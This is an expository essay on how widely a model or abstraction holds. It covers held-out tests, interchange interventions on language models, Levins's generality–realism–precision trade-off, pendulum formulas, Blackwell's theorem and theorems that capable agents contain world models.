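Decoders fitted to the scrambled input worked well in the half they were trained on but very poorly in the other. After the network had learned eight tasks, a decoder for a new yes-or-no question was more than 90% correct in the unseen half, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test, the decoder had to predict the value of a latent variable rather than a category. After the network had learned nine tasks, the decoder explained more than 80% of the variation in the unseen half.

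The result depended on which tasks the networks learned. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random, so that the latent variables were no longer a useful guide to the answer. Networks trained only on these grid tasks didn't develop a representation that carried over well, but networks trained on 15 of the original tasks did, even when they also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks.

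This evidence is stronger than a theoretical bound because it comes from performance in the new conditions. But the unseen half still used the same five variables, and the experimenters could hold out half of the space only because they had built it. With real data, people hold out whatever groups they have, such as hospitals, years or cameras.

A held-out test also provides stronger evidence when it includes more environments. Model B stayed within a tolerance of 0.10 in all ten hospitals where it was tested. If those hospitals were a random sample, B could still fail in as many as 26% of all hospitals, since a model with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing in ten out of ten. Testing thousands more patients from the same ten hospitals wouldn't lower that 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model works in at least 99% of hospitals would require testing it in 299 randomly chosen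 hospitals without a failure.

### Swapping a network's internal states

A held-out test gives a score for each group of conditions that the experimenter chose beforehand. Researchers who study trained neural networks have begun to test pairs of individual inputs instead, and to use the results to find the groups. Here the detailed system is the network, the abstraction is a simple algorithm that the network might be following, and the situations are the inputs.

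The basic test is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. The researchers run the network on 7 + 5 + 4 and record the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace that part of the state with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now calculate 12 + 3 and answer 15. If it had instead stored the sum of the last two numbers there, it would calculate 1 + 9 and answer 10. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the hypothesis:

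accuracy = (number of swaps where the network gives the predicted output) / (number of swaps).

The relevant part of the state isn't labelled, so researchers first have to search for the part that behaves most like the hypothesised variable.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network kept the three numbers separate in the first four of its twelve layers and had the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was right for some swaps and wrong for others. They ask whether an accuracy of 70% means that a hypothesis is mostly right or that it is misleading.

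One method lets different hypotheses cover different inputs. For each hypothesis, it tests all pairs of inputs in both directions and scores each pair 0, ½ or 1. It then looks for the largest group of inputs whose average score meets a required accuracy, assigns that group to the hypothesis that achieved it, and repeats the search with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the trivial hypothesis that the network has the final answer somewhere, which passes every test but explains nothing. The *strength* of the whole description is the share of inputs that don't need the trivial hypothesis.

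Strength, which is a measure of range, trades off with accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues measured this on a second task, in which the network evaluated short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. The accuracy they required is the tolerance. When they required perfect accuracy, no single hypothesis in one comparison covered more than 50% of inputs, but a combination of two covered 75%. In another comparison, single hypotheses covered less than half of the inputs, while a combination covered 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all 64 inputs, so strength no longer distinguished the hypotheses.

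### Finding where a description holds

With 64 inputs, or even the 1,000 in the addition task, researchers can test every pair. For most language tasks they can't, so they need a way to extend the map to untested inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a four-step method for doing this.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its mistakes don't look like faults in the hypothesis.
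2. Find a part of the network's state that seems to hold the variable in the hypothesis.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each input, and link two inputs if swapping that part of the state gives the predicted output in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a link. These are the inputs for which the hypothesis holds.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

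Finding the largest such group is generally intractable, so the search starts from the ten inputs with the most links and adds others one at a time. It may therefore miss the largest group.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a network they had trained to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple facts about six symbols, such as whether two of them are the same. They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis, that a certain part of the state in layer 7 holds the final answer. This hypothesis had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. In the graph, the inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "p and q" was true. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, but many swaps between the groups failed.

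The reason is that this part of the state holds only r. When "p and q" is false, the answer equals r, so r looks like the answer. If r is true in the input that supplies the state, both the hypothesis and the network give "true". The table shows what happens if r is false in that input.

| "p and q" in the input that receives the state | "p and q" in the input that supplies it | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
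|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false |

If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, the last two rows account for about 19% of all swaps. A part of the state that held only r would therefore score 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. The errors follow an exact rule, although the overall score looks like that of a roughly correct hypothesis with some noise.

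Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into p and q. This recovered the whole algorithm from the crude starting point. It also ruled out the alternative "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answers as the recovered algorithm.

The next test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contained ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked, for example, who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the network finds the position of the right statement in the list and then looks up the name there. Only 24% of pairs had a link. The hypothesis held mostly for inputs that asked about the first three statements or the last one, and failed for questions about the middle ones. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2025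 by checking each position separately.

Li and colleagues also used the boundary to decide which new inputs to accept. When they accepted only questions about those four positions, interchange intervention accuracy was 90%. A classifier that used features of the network's internal state reached 98%, so whether the hypothesis holds depends on more than the statement's position.

The last test was a search for the part of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, that holds the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and other facts. The best candidate was only 14.3% accurate. In the graph, English-speaking cities formed one dense group and Spanish-speaking cities formed another. Swaps within each group were about 98% accurate, but swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed.

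These two high scores are much weaker evidence than they look. If both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay "English", so a swap that had no effect at all would pass. The same problem affects the logic-task inputs for which "p and q" is true, because the correct answer to all of them is "true". In the task with ten statements, by contrast, swapping the state between the first position and the last should change the answer, and it does. A group of inputs should count as part of a hypothesis's range only if the hypothesis predicts different outcomes within it. Li and colleagues similarly conclude from the cities that the candidate separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

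The method also needs a task and a hypothesis to start from. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

Like the hypotheses about the clockmaker, all the results from swaps concern how widely a description of a network holds, not how widely the network's own model of the world is accurate. Li and colleagues first exclude the inputs that the network answers wrongly, so their maps leave out the cases where that model fails.

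### Which situations count?

Every method here starts from a list or distribution of situations that somebody chose, and the result can depend on that choice. Suppose the hospital group counts the tenth hospital's ten wards as separate environments, each with an error of 0.30. At a tolerance of 0.05, model A's coverage falls from 9 environments in 10 to 9 in 19, although neither the model nor the hospitals have changed.

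Treating environments as random draws from a distribution Q makes the choice explicit but doesn't remove it. Eastwood and colleagues argue that the differences between past environments indicate what differences to expect in future, but they acknowledge that Q is often unknown. Singh and colleagues cite the statistician Peter Walley's argument that assuming such a distribution amounts to assuming that future data will resemble past data, which is the assumption that people who study new environments wanted to avoid. The other methods depend on similar choices. Researchers have to choose the centre of a neighbourhood and a way of measuring distance, the five variables in Johnston and Fusi's test, and the set of prompts for Li and colleagues' graph.

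The choice matters less if the result is a boundary instead of a percentage. A clockmaker who knew that the simple pendulum formula is accurate to within 1% up to about 23 degrees could have predicted that it would fit more clocks once their swings became narrower. "The first three statements and the last" is also a boundary, though a rougher one. But a boundary covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. The 23-degree limit assumes a pendulum with nothing to slow it down, so it can't be used to judge how well the formula fits one that swings in water.

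## Must a model lose accuracy to gain range, and can any two models be ranked?

The best-known claim that a model must lose accuracy to gain range comes from Levins, who wrote in 1966 that no manageable model in population biology can maximise generality, realism and precision together. He did not define the three terms. Roughly, generality is how many systems a model applies to, realism is how well its assumptions match what happens in those systems, and precision is how specific the model is.

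Levins thought that population biologists had responded by giving up one of the three.

| What they gave up | Who did it | What their models were like |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Fishery biologists, among others | A few carefully measured parameters and numerical predictions for one population over a short time |
| Realism | Most physicists who had moved into biology | General equations for predators and prey, with exact solutions but no time lags or crowding |
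| Precision | Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur | Graphs and curves that only had to rise or fall, giving predictions such as "more in the tropics than in temperate regions" |

The physicists hoped that their unrealistic assumptions would cancel out, and that any mismatch with nature would show them where to complicate the equations. Levins preferred to give up precision because he cared more about qualitative results than about numbers.

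### When several models agree

Even a loosely specified model contains artificial assumptions, and a result may come from those assumptions instead of from the biology. Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and looking for results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a shared result a robust theorem.

His main example is that species evolve to tolerate a wider variety of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry. A specialist plant leaves 3 descendants in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in either. Growth multiplies from year to year, so over one wet year and one dry year the specialist's numbers change by a factor of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the generalist's by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the generalist wins. Now suppose instead that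 wet and dry are small patches of ground, and every plant's life takes in many patches of both kinds. Success then depends on the average, which is 1.6 for the specialist and 1.2 for the generalist, so the specialist wins even though conditions are just as varied.

Levins reached this conclusion with three models. In the first, he compared success in separate habitats, as in this example. In the second, conditions vary continuously and the population has a fixed total of fitness to spread over them. If conditions change over time, the best spread matches how often each condition occurs, so more variable conditions favour a broader spread. These two models identify the best possible population but don't show that evolution would produce it, so Levins added a third with explicit genetics, in which one gene comes in two versions, and found the same pattern.

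Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to this use of agreement. If we know that one of several models is true, anything they all imply must be true, but if all of them are false, their agreement doesn't prove that what they imply is true.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that his models are only partly false. Each one combines a shared core, C, with its own simplification, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the result R when combined with any of these simplifications, then

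C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ …) implies R.

If the simplifications cover every acceptable alternative, one of them must hold, so C implies R on its own. Biologists still need observations to check C.

The logic is sound, but nobody can list every acceptable alternative, so the value of the agreement depends on how much the models differ. One of Levins's own examples from 1966, the claim that species with a high growth rate, r, have smaller average populations, shows the danger of relying on models that share an assumption. According to Levins, the claim follows from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, in which a population x grows until it reaches K, the number that its environment can support. It also follows from a model of many predators and prey that has no K. But Levins traced both results to the same unintended effect of r, which is that a high r also makes an oversized population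 crash faster.

Adding a steady loss to predators, −px, can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. For example, if K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5. The two original models agreed because they shared an artefact.

### What precision costs

Matthewson and Weisberg, in their 2009 paper on trade-offs, separated three claims that people make when they call something a trade-off between two qualities.

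- In a *strict trade-off*, more of one quality always means less of the other.
- In an *increase trade-off*, both can't rise together, but one can rise while the other stays the same.
- In a *Levins trade-off*, both can't be at their maximum together, but a poor model may still improve in both.

They argue that precision has a strict trade-off with the number of possible targets. The argument concerns sets of models, because an equation whose parameters have no exact values describes many models at once. For example, dN/dt = rN describes a population N growing at a rate r. If a biologist specifies only that r is between 2% and 6% a year, the equation describes one model for each rate in that interval. Narrowing the interval to between 3% and 5% increases precision but removes some of the models, so a possible population that grows at 6% no longer matches any model exactly.

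A tolerance doesn't change this. If the biologist accepts an error of half a percentage point, the original set covers rates from 1.5% to 6.5% and the narrower set covers 2.5% to 5.5%. The wider interval contains the narrower one, which shows that the original set is more general. Counting the possible populations wouldn't show this, because both intervals include infinitely many.

Making a description more precise can't add *actual* targets, and how many it removes depends on how alike those targets are. Electrons all have the same mass, as far as anyone can tell, so a description that gives this mass correctly to eight digits instead of two rules out countless possible particles but no actual electron. Adult cane toads, by contrast, weigh from under 100 grams to more than 2 kilograms. A description that covers weights from 50 grams to 3 kilograms fits nearly all of them, while one that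 covers only 500 to 510 grams fits very few. This may partly explain why physicists have models that are both precise and general, while ecologists usually have to choose between precision and generality.

None of this shows that a more accurate model must have a narrower range, because precision isn't accuracy. The argument also doesn't apply to comparisons between models of different forms, such as one that includes crowding and one that doesn't.

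This matters for the claim that scientists need several models. Goldsby (2013), in *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, points out that Levins argued from trade-offs to that conclusion in two ways, and argues that a trade-off between generality and precision can't support one of them. Such a trade-off certainly gives someone who wants only accuracy no reason to keep several models.

### Can a model improve in every respect?

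Orzack and Sober denied that generality, realism and precision have to conflict. They defined a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables known to have an effect, and precise if it gives exact numerical predictions. Then they compared two equations for the growth of a population:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN².

The extra term represents the effect of crowding. Setting α to zero gives the simpler equation, so the longer one covers every population the simpler one does, and also those where crowding matters. It includes one more cause, and its predictions are just as exact once r and α have values. By these definitions, it is more general and more realistic, with no loss of precision.

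Levins replied that he had never denied this could happen. He claimed that nobody can *maximise* all three, and that a bad enough model can always improve in every way. He asked readers to picture each available model as a point on a graph, with generality along one axis and realism along the other. A poor model lies near the origin, where almost any change improves both. Closer to the edge of the region that contains the available models, fewer changes improve both, and at the edge itself, improving one means giving up some of the other. A single model is best in both respects only if the region has a corner that lies furthest in both directions, as a rectangle does. Levins thought anyone who believes population biology is like that has to show it. He also argued that if adding terms always made a model better in all three ways, nobody would have a reason to stop adding them.

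Levins also questioned the example. The longer equation covers both kinds of population only while α is left unspecified. To predict the size of a particular population, a biologist has to choose a value, and even a tiny negative number gives a very different result from zero. With r at 0.1, a population levels off at 1,000 if α = −0.0001 and at 100,000 if α = −0.000001, but grows for ever if α = 0. Orzack and Sober accepted that filling in the numbers makes a model less general, but thought the point trivial. It seems more important than that, since everyone who wants a numerical prediction has to fill in the numbers.

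Adding variables can even make a model less realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic, if vague. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model becomes more detailed but leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Levins concluded that nobody can rank models for realism without knowing what question they are meant to answer.

In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003), the philosopher Jay Odenbaugh argues that Orzack and Sober were discussing logical relations between the properties of models, while Levins was discussing what people with limited abilities can do with complex systems. This reading fits Levins's reasons, one of which was that some parameters would take a lifetime to measure. It also weakens his claim, because practical limits change, and a trade-off that held for ecologists with the computers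 of 1966 may not hold now.

Levins did give practical reasons that better computers don't remove. Modellers usually start with the variables they know best, so the ones they add later tend to be harder to measure. For example, a model of an epidemic may need to include how medical bureaucracies will respond to the outbreak. Complicated models are also often more sensitive to small errors in their parameters. Levins observed in 1993 that very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simpler ones.

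Orzack and Sober worried that Levins's view would make the choice of model a matter of taste, when scientists should choose between models by their assumptions and fit to the data. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, agrees that this would be unacceptable but denies that it follows from Levins's view, because models with different virtues can answer different questions. One of her examples is a calculation the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1968.

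In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, there are 2N copies. If each copy mutates with probability u per generation, 2Nu new mutations appear. A mutation that has no effect on survival has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to the whole population, the same as every other copy. The rate at which such mutations take over is therefore

2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

The size of the population cancels out. If u is one in a million, one mutation spreads to every member every million generations on average, whether the population has a thousand members or a billion.

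Kimura's model is general and precise but unrealistic, since hardly any mutation has exactly no effect. Geneticists still find it useful because they can use it to predict what would happen without natural selection. In 1991, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared a gene in related species of fruit fly. If the mutations were neutral, the ratio of changes that alter the gene's protein to changes that don't should be the same between species as within them. It was higher between species, which they took as evidence that selection had favoured some of the changes. Adding selection to the model would make it more realistic but remove the baseline that this test needs.

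### Range and the available experiments

According to the philosopher Collin Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, modellers want both parameters they can check against available experiments and models they can apply in many contexts. Pursuing one aim tends to make the other harder, because experiments usually involve one particular system, often a small one over a short time. This practical conflict has little to do with precision.

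In a 1994 study of beetles, Kenneth Wilson put experiment first. The beetles lay their eggs on seeds, and larvae in the same seed compete for food, so a female gains less from each additional egg. Biologists had several models of how many eggs she should lay. Wilson ran eight experiments on a single population, measuring, for example, how competition affects a beetle's weight and how weight affects the number of eggs it later lays. He could then compare the models with real behaviour in detail, but his measurements would be hard to apply to any other species.

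The statistician Ronald Fisher did the reverse in 1930, with a theory of natural selection that applies to any population. Its central quantity is the growth rate of each genetic type. Fisher admitted that biologists would never have all the information needed to calculate how a real population would change, partly because there are often more possible genetic types than organisms.

Modellers can sometimes have both accuracy and range. Physicists who study materials often use quantities at an intermediate scale, much larger than an atom but much smaller than the whole sample. These quantities are stable enough to measure, and they depend so little on the atoms that the same model works for many materials. Rice therefore calls the conflict between the two aims an attenuation: success in one makes the other more difficult but not impossible. How difficult depends on the system and the instruments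 available, and knowing this is more useful than knowing whether a trade-off exists in general.

### Three pendulum formulas

We can use the pendulum to check whether one model is better than another everywhere. Here are three formulas for its period, where T₀ = 2π√(L/g) and θ is the amplitude in radians.

- The *simple formula* gives T₀ for every swing.
- The *corrected formula* gives T₀(1 + θ²/16).
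- The *fitted constant* gives 1.0732 T₀ for every swing, which is the right answer at 60 degrees.

| Amplitude | Error of the simple formula | Error of the corrected formula | Error of the fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.2% | 0.0003% | 7.1% |
| 30° | 1.7% | 0.03% | 5.5% |
| 60° | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 90° | 15.3% | 2.2% | 9.1% |

The corrected formula is more accurate than the simple one at every amplitude above zero. The exact period is T₀ times a series in powers of the amplitude θ, 1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …, and every term is positive. The simple formula keeps only the 1. The corrected formula also keeps θ²/16, so it is closer to the true period, though still a little below it. With a tolerance of 1%, its range is about 74 degrees, compared with 23 for the simple formula. A model can therefore gain range and accuracy at the same time, although here the corrected formula requires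 an extra measurement, the amplitude.

Without that measurement, the user knows only the length of the cord and has to predict the same period for every swing, so extending the range means losing accuracy on narrow swings. For example, with a tolerance of 4%, multiplying the simple formula by 1.035 extends its range from 46 degrees to about 62, but raises the error at 10 degrees from 0.2% to 3.3%.

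One model *dominates* another if its error is smaller in at least one situation and larger in none. The corrected formula dominates the simple one. Neither the simple formula nor the fitted constant dominates the other, because the simple formula is more accurate below about 43 degrees and the constant is more accurate above that.

We can also rank two models by checking whether one's range contains the other's. With a tolerance of 1%, the simple formula works from 0 to 23 degrees and the fitted constant from 56 to 64. These ranges don't overlap, so this test can't rank those two models. The corrected formula ranks above both because its range, 0 to 74 degrees, contains theirs.

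But the fitted constant is more accurate than the corrected formula between about 58 and 62 degrees, so the corrected formula doesn't dominate it. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the corrected formula works only up to about 42 degrees, while the constant still works in a narrow band around 60. A ranking by range can therefore disappear when the tolerance changes.

The two methods agree if model A's range contains model B's at every tolerance, which happens exactly when A's error is never larger than B's in the same situation. If A's error is never larger, A is within any given tolerance wherever B is. If A's error is larger in some situation, then at a tolerance equal to B's error there, that situation is inside B's range but outside A's.

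A stricter tolerance can only shrink a given model's range or leave it the same, as happened when Pîslar and colleagues demanded more accuracy from their descriptions of GPT-2 small. This describes how one model's range depends on a user's demands, and doesn't prevent someone from finding a better model.

### Blackwell's theorem

One abstraction can also be better than another because of what it lets people find out. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every purpose.

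A source gives a signal s with a probability P(s | ω) that depends on the state of the world, ω. A decision problem consists of some actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and the probability of each state before the signal arrives. Blackwell's theorem, for finitely many states and signals, is that source A serves every decision problem at least as well as source B exactly when B is a noisy version of A. This means that there are probabilities G(t | s), the same in every state, such that

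P_B(t | ω) = Σ G(t | s) P_A(s | ω), summing over A's signals s,

for every signal t that B can give. In other words, someone who sees only A's signal could produce B's signals by following a rule that may involve chance but doesn't require knowing anything else about the world.

One half of the proof is easy. If B is a noisy version of A, a person who has A can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with B, so they can do at least as well with A as with B.

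The other half uses geometry. B's probabilities form a table of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The tables that someone could produce by adding noise to A form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If B's table lies outside the set, a flat surface separates it from the set. The numbers that describe this surface can be turned into the payoffs of a decision problem in which B does better than A.

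When a die is rolled, one person learns whether the number is odd or even, and another learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Neither source of information is a noisy version of the other. The first person can answer "odd or even?" with certainty. They can also answer "low or high?" better than chance, because two of the three even numbers are high and two of the three odd numbers are low. The reverse is true for the second person. The table compares these sources with two others.

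| What the person learns | Chance of answering "odd or even?" correctly | Chance of answering "low or high?" correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 100% | 67% |
| Low or high | 67% | 100% |
| Odd or even, from a report that is wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 63% |
| Which pair it is in: 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6 | 50% | 83% |

The unreliable report is a noisy version of the reliable one, so it does worse on both questions, and by Blackwell's theorem it cannot do better on any other. Someone who saw the number itself would do at least as well as someone who saw any of the four signals, since they could work out each signal from the number.

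The pairs show why the amount of information can't settle such comparisons. Learning which pair a number is in provides about 1.58 bits, and learning whether it is odd or even provides 1 bit. But every pair contains one odd number and one even number, so the source with more bits doesn't help determine whether the number is odd or even.

These sources are abstractions of the die, since each merges some of its six states. When two abstractions contain no randomness, one is a noisy version of the other only if it merges every pair of states that the other merges. Odd or even merges 1 with 5 but not with 2, while low or high merges 1 with 2 but not with 5, so neither is a noisy version of the other.

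Blackwell's theorem assumes that users know how likely each signal is in each state and can work out what to do without time or effort. It therefore ranks abstractions by what they reveal, not by how accurately people predict from them. Someone who wrongly believed that most even numbers were low would do worse than guessing if they were told that the number was even and asked whether it was low or high. Likewise, a more detailed model can lead to worse choices if its extra details are wrong.

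### Choosing when there is no order

When neither model dominates, a user can choose between them by deciding which situations matter most. The simple formula suits a clockmaker who works with narrow swings, while the fitted constant suits someone who times 60-degree swings. If every swing is either 10 or 60 degrees, the simple formula has the lower average error when at least half are 10 degrees. In the die example, it is better to learn whether the roll is odd or even if more than half of the questions will be about that.

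If one model's error is never larger than another's, its average error can't be larger either, however the user weights the situations. The choice depends on the weights only when each model is more accurate in some situations. Publishing the weights at which the preference changes is then more informative than publishing a single score, because readers who disagree about the weights can each compare their own with that threshold.

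A model that is always more accurate can still be the worse choice once cost is counted. The corrected pendulum formula is always closer than the simple one, but a clockmaker who would need a new instrument to measure the amplitude may not want to buy it for an improvement of less than 0.02%. When the user cares about cost as well as accuracy, somebody has to decide how much the accuracy is worth.

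A purpose can supply many of these weights, but usually not all. A clockmaker's purpose determines that narrow swings matter, but not whether losing ten seconds every day is worse than losing a minute once a week, or how much weight to give situations nobody has met yet.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general answer to that last question in 2007, as part of a definition of machine intelligence. They gave every environment that a computer program can describe a weight that depends on its simplicity. An agent π then has the score

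Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summing over environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight. The same weights could give an average score to a model, with its accuracy in each environment taking the place of the reward.

These weights depend on the programming language, because the length of a program does. Suppose that one language takes 10 bits to describe a world of 10-degree swings and 13 bits to describe a world of 60-degree swings. The narrow swings then get eight times as much weight as the wide ones, and the simple formula has an average error of 0.9%, compared with 6.3% for the fitted constant. In a language where the lengths are swapped, the constant has the lower average error, at 0.8% compared with 6.1% for the formula.

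Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This makes little difference in the long run to Solomonoff's method of prediction, because a smaller starting weight adds only a limited amount to the total loss. But in Legg and Hutter's score, a 100-bit change in K can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and more data won't correct this because the weights are part of the score's definition.

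In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the score depends so heavily on the language that it is entirely subjective. They also proved that no agent dominates any other over all the environments that a program can describe. When two agents act differently, each one's choice is rewarded in some environment that punishes the other's. The corrected pendulum formula could dominate the simple one only because the comparison was limited to pendulums that obey the same equation of motion.

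## Does success in many situations show that an agent has an accurate model?

An agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure does well in many environments. Several theorems now support the natural view that such an agent must have an accurate model of those environments. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Experiments on trained networks seem to support his view.

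The oldest theorem is from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The "model" can also be trivial. If a heater that is always on keeps a shed at the right temperature, the rule "always on" counts as a model of the shed. The 2025 paper proves that every good regulator has a model in a different sense, but that model may be trivial too.

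In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data if it keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment.

### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The "world model" in the title is a list of estimates of these transition probabilities.

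A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of steps in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. An agent may also have a choice of sequences, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n,

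chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success,

where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. Before pushing, the robot must raise or lower its arm. If it raises its arm, it succeeds when the door opens on at most r of the next ten pushes. If it lowers its arm, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times.

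| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Lower |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Lower |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Raise |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Raise |

A perfect robot switches from lowering its arm to raising it between r = 2 and r = 3. An observer who sees only this switch can work out that the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. With goals of 100 pushes, the same method narrows the range to 29.6% to 30.6%.

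A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It could therefore get r = 2 or r = 3 wrong, but not r = 1 or r = 4. In general, if p is the true probability of a transition, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two steps to the goal and the opening choice adds one, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. When δ is zero, the formula is the usual standard error for a frequency measured over (n − 1)/2 pushes. A failure rate of 0.9 has the same effect as dividing the number of pushes by ten. The limits for the door, in percentage points, are as follows.

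| Failure rate δ | 10 pushes | 100 pushes | 1,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 45.8 | 14.5 | 4.6 |

So an agent that meets this standard for long enough goals must have precise information about its environment, even if it usually fails. The limit on error is much less useful for rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent with goals of 100 tries could still be wrong by 0.3 percentage points, about three times the true probability.

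Success shows that an agent has an accurate model only if the goals are long. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is perfect at goals that concern only the next step, we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. A burglar who always picks the key most likely to open a lock needs to know which key is best, but not whether it works 51% or 99% of the time.

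In the experiment, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from random exploration. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4%.

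The bets in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities, so good answers reveal those probabilities. Success at ordinary goals need not reveal them. A robot can deliver parcels all year without showing that it could choose correctly between three openings in ten and four in ten. Richens and colleagues need only a small subset of the possible goals for their proof, and expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work, but nobody has shown that everyday tasks form such a set. They also stress that the theorem concerns information contained in the agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

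### Randomness and average performance

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, so it could meet a weaker requirement without knowing anything.

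Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The robot could choose between "the door opens on the next push" and "the door sticks several times in a row". If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the robot should bet on three failures in a row (34%) over one opening, but on one opening over four failures (24%). Those two choices put the door's chance of opening between 28% and 32%. With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

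Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the demand for a minimum performance on every goal with a limit on the average shortfall. When one of two bets must win, the shortfall depends on how often the agent makes the worse bet, w, and on how far the better bet's chance is from one half, m:

shortfall = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better bet wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3, and an agent that makes the wrong bet one time in ten has a shortfall of 7.5%. If the better bet wins 51% of the time, the same mistakes cost only 0.4%. Performance on nearly even bets therefore says little about what the agent knows, and the theorem has to rely on the others. For n tries and an average shortfall of d, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

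√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + d(1 + 2γ)/(4γ),

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here γ is the smallest m that counts as informative, and it can take any value between 0 and ½.

With γ = 0.25 and an average shortfall of 2%, the second term is 3 percentage points regardless of goal length. In the earlier theorem, by contrast, longer goals could make the limit as small as one liked. An agent with good average performance may know nothing about a few transitions, and longer goals won't change that if those transitions make up only a small part of the test. Real evaluations usually report averages, so this weaker guarantee is the more relevant one.

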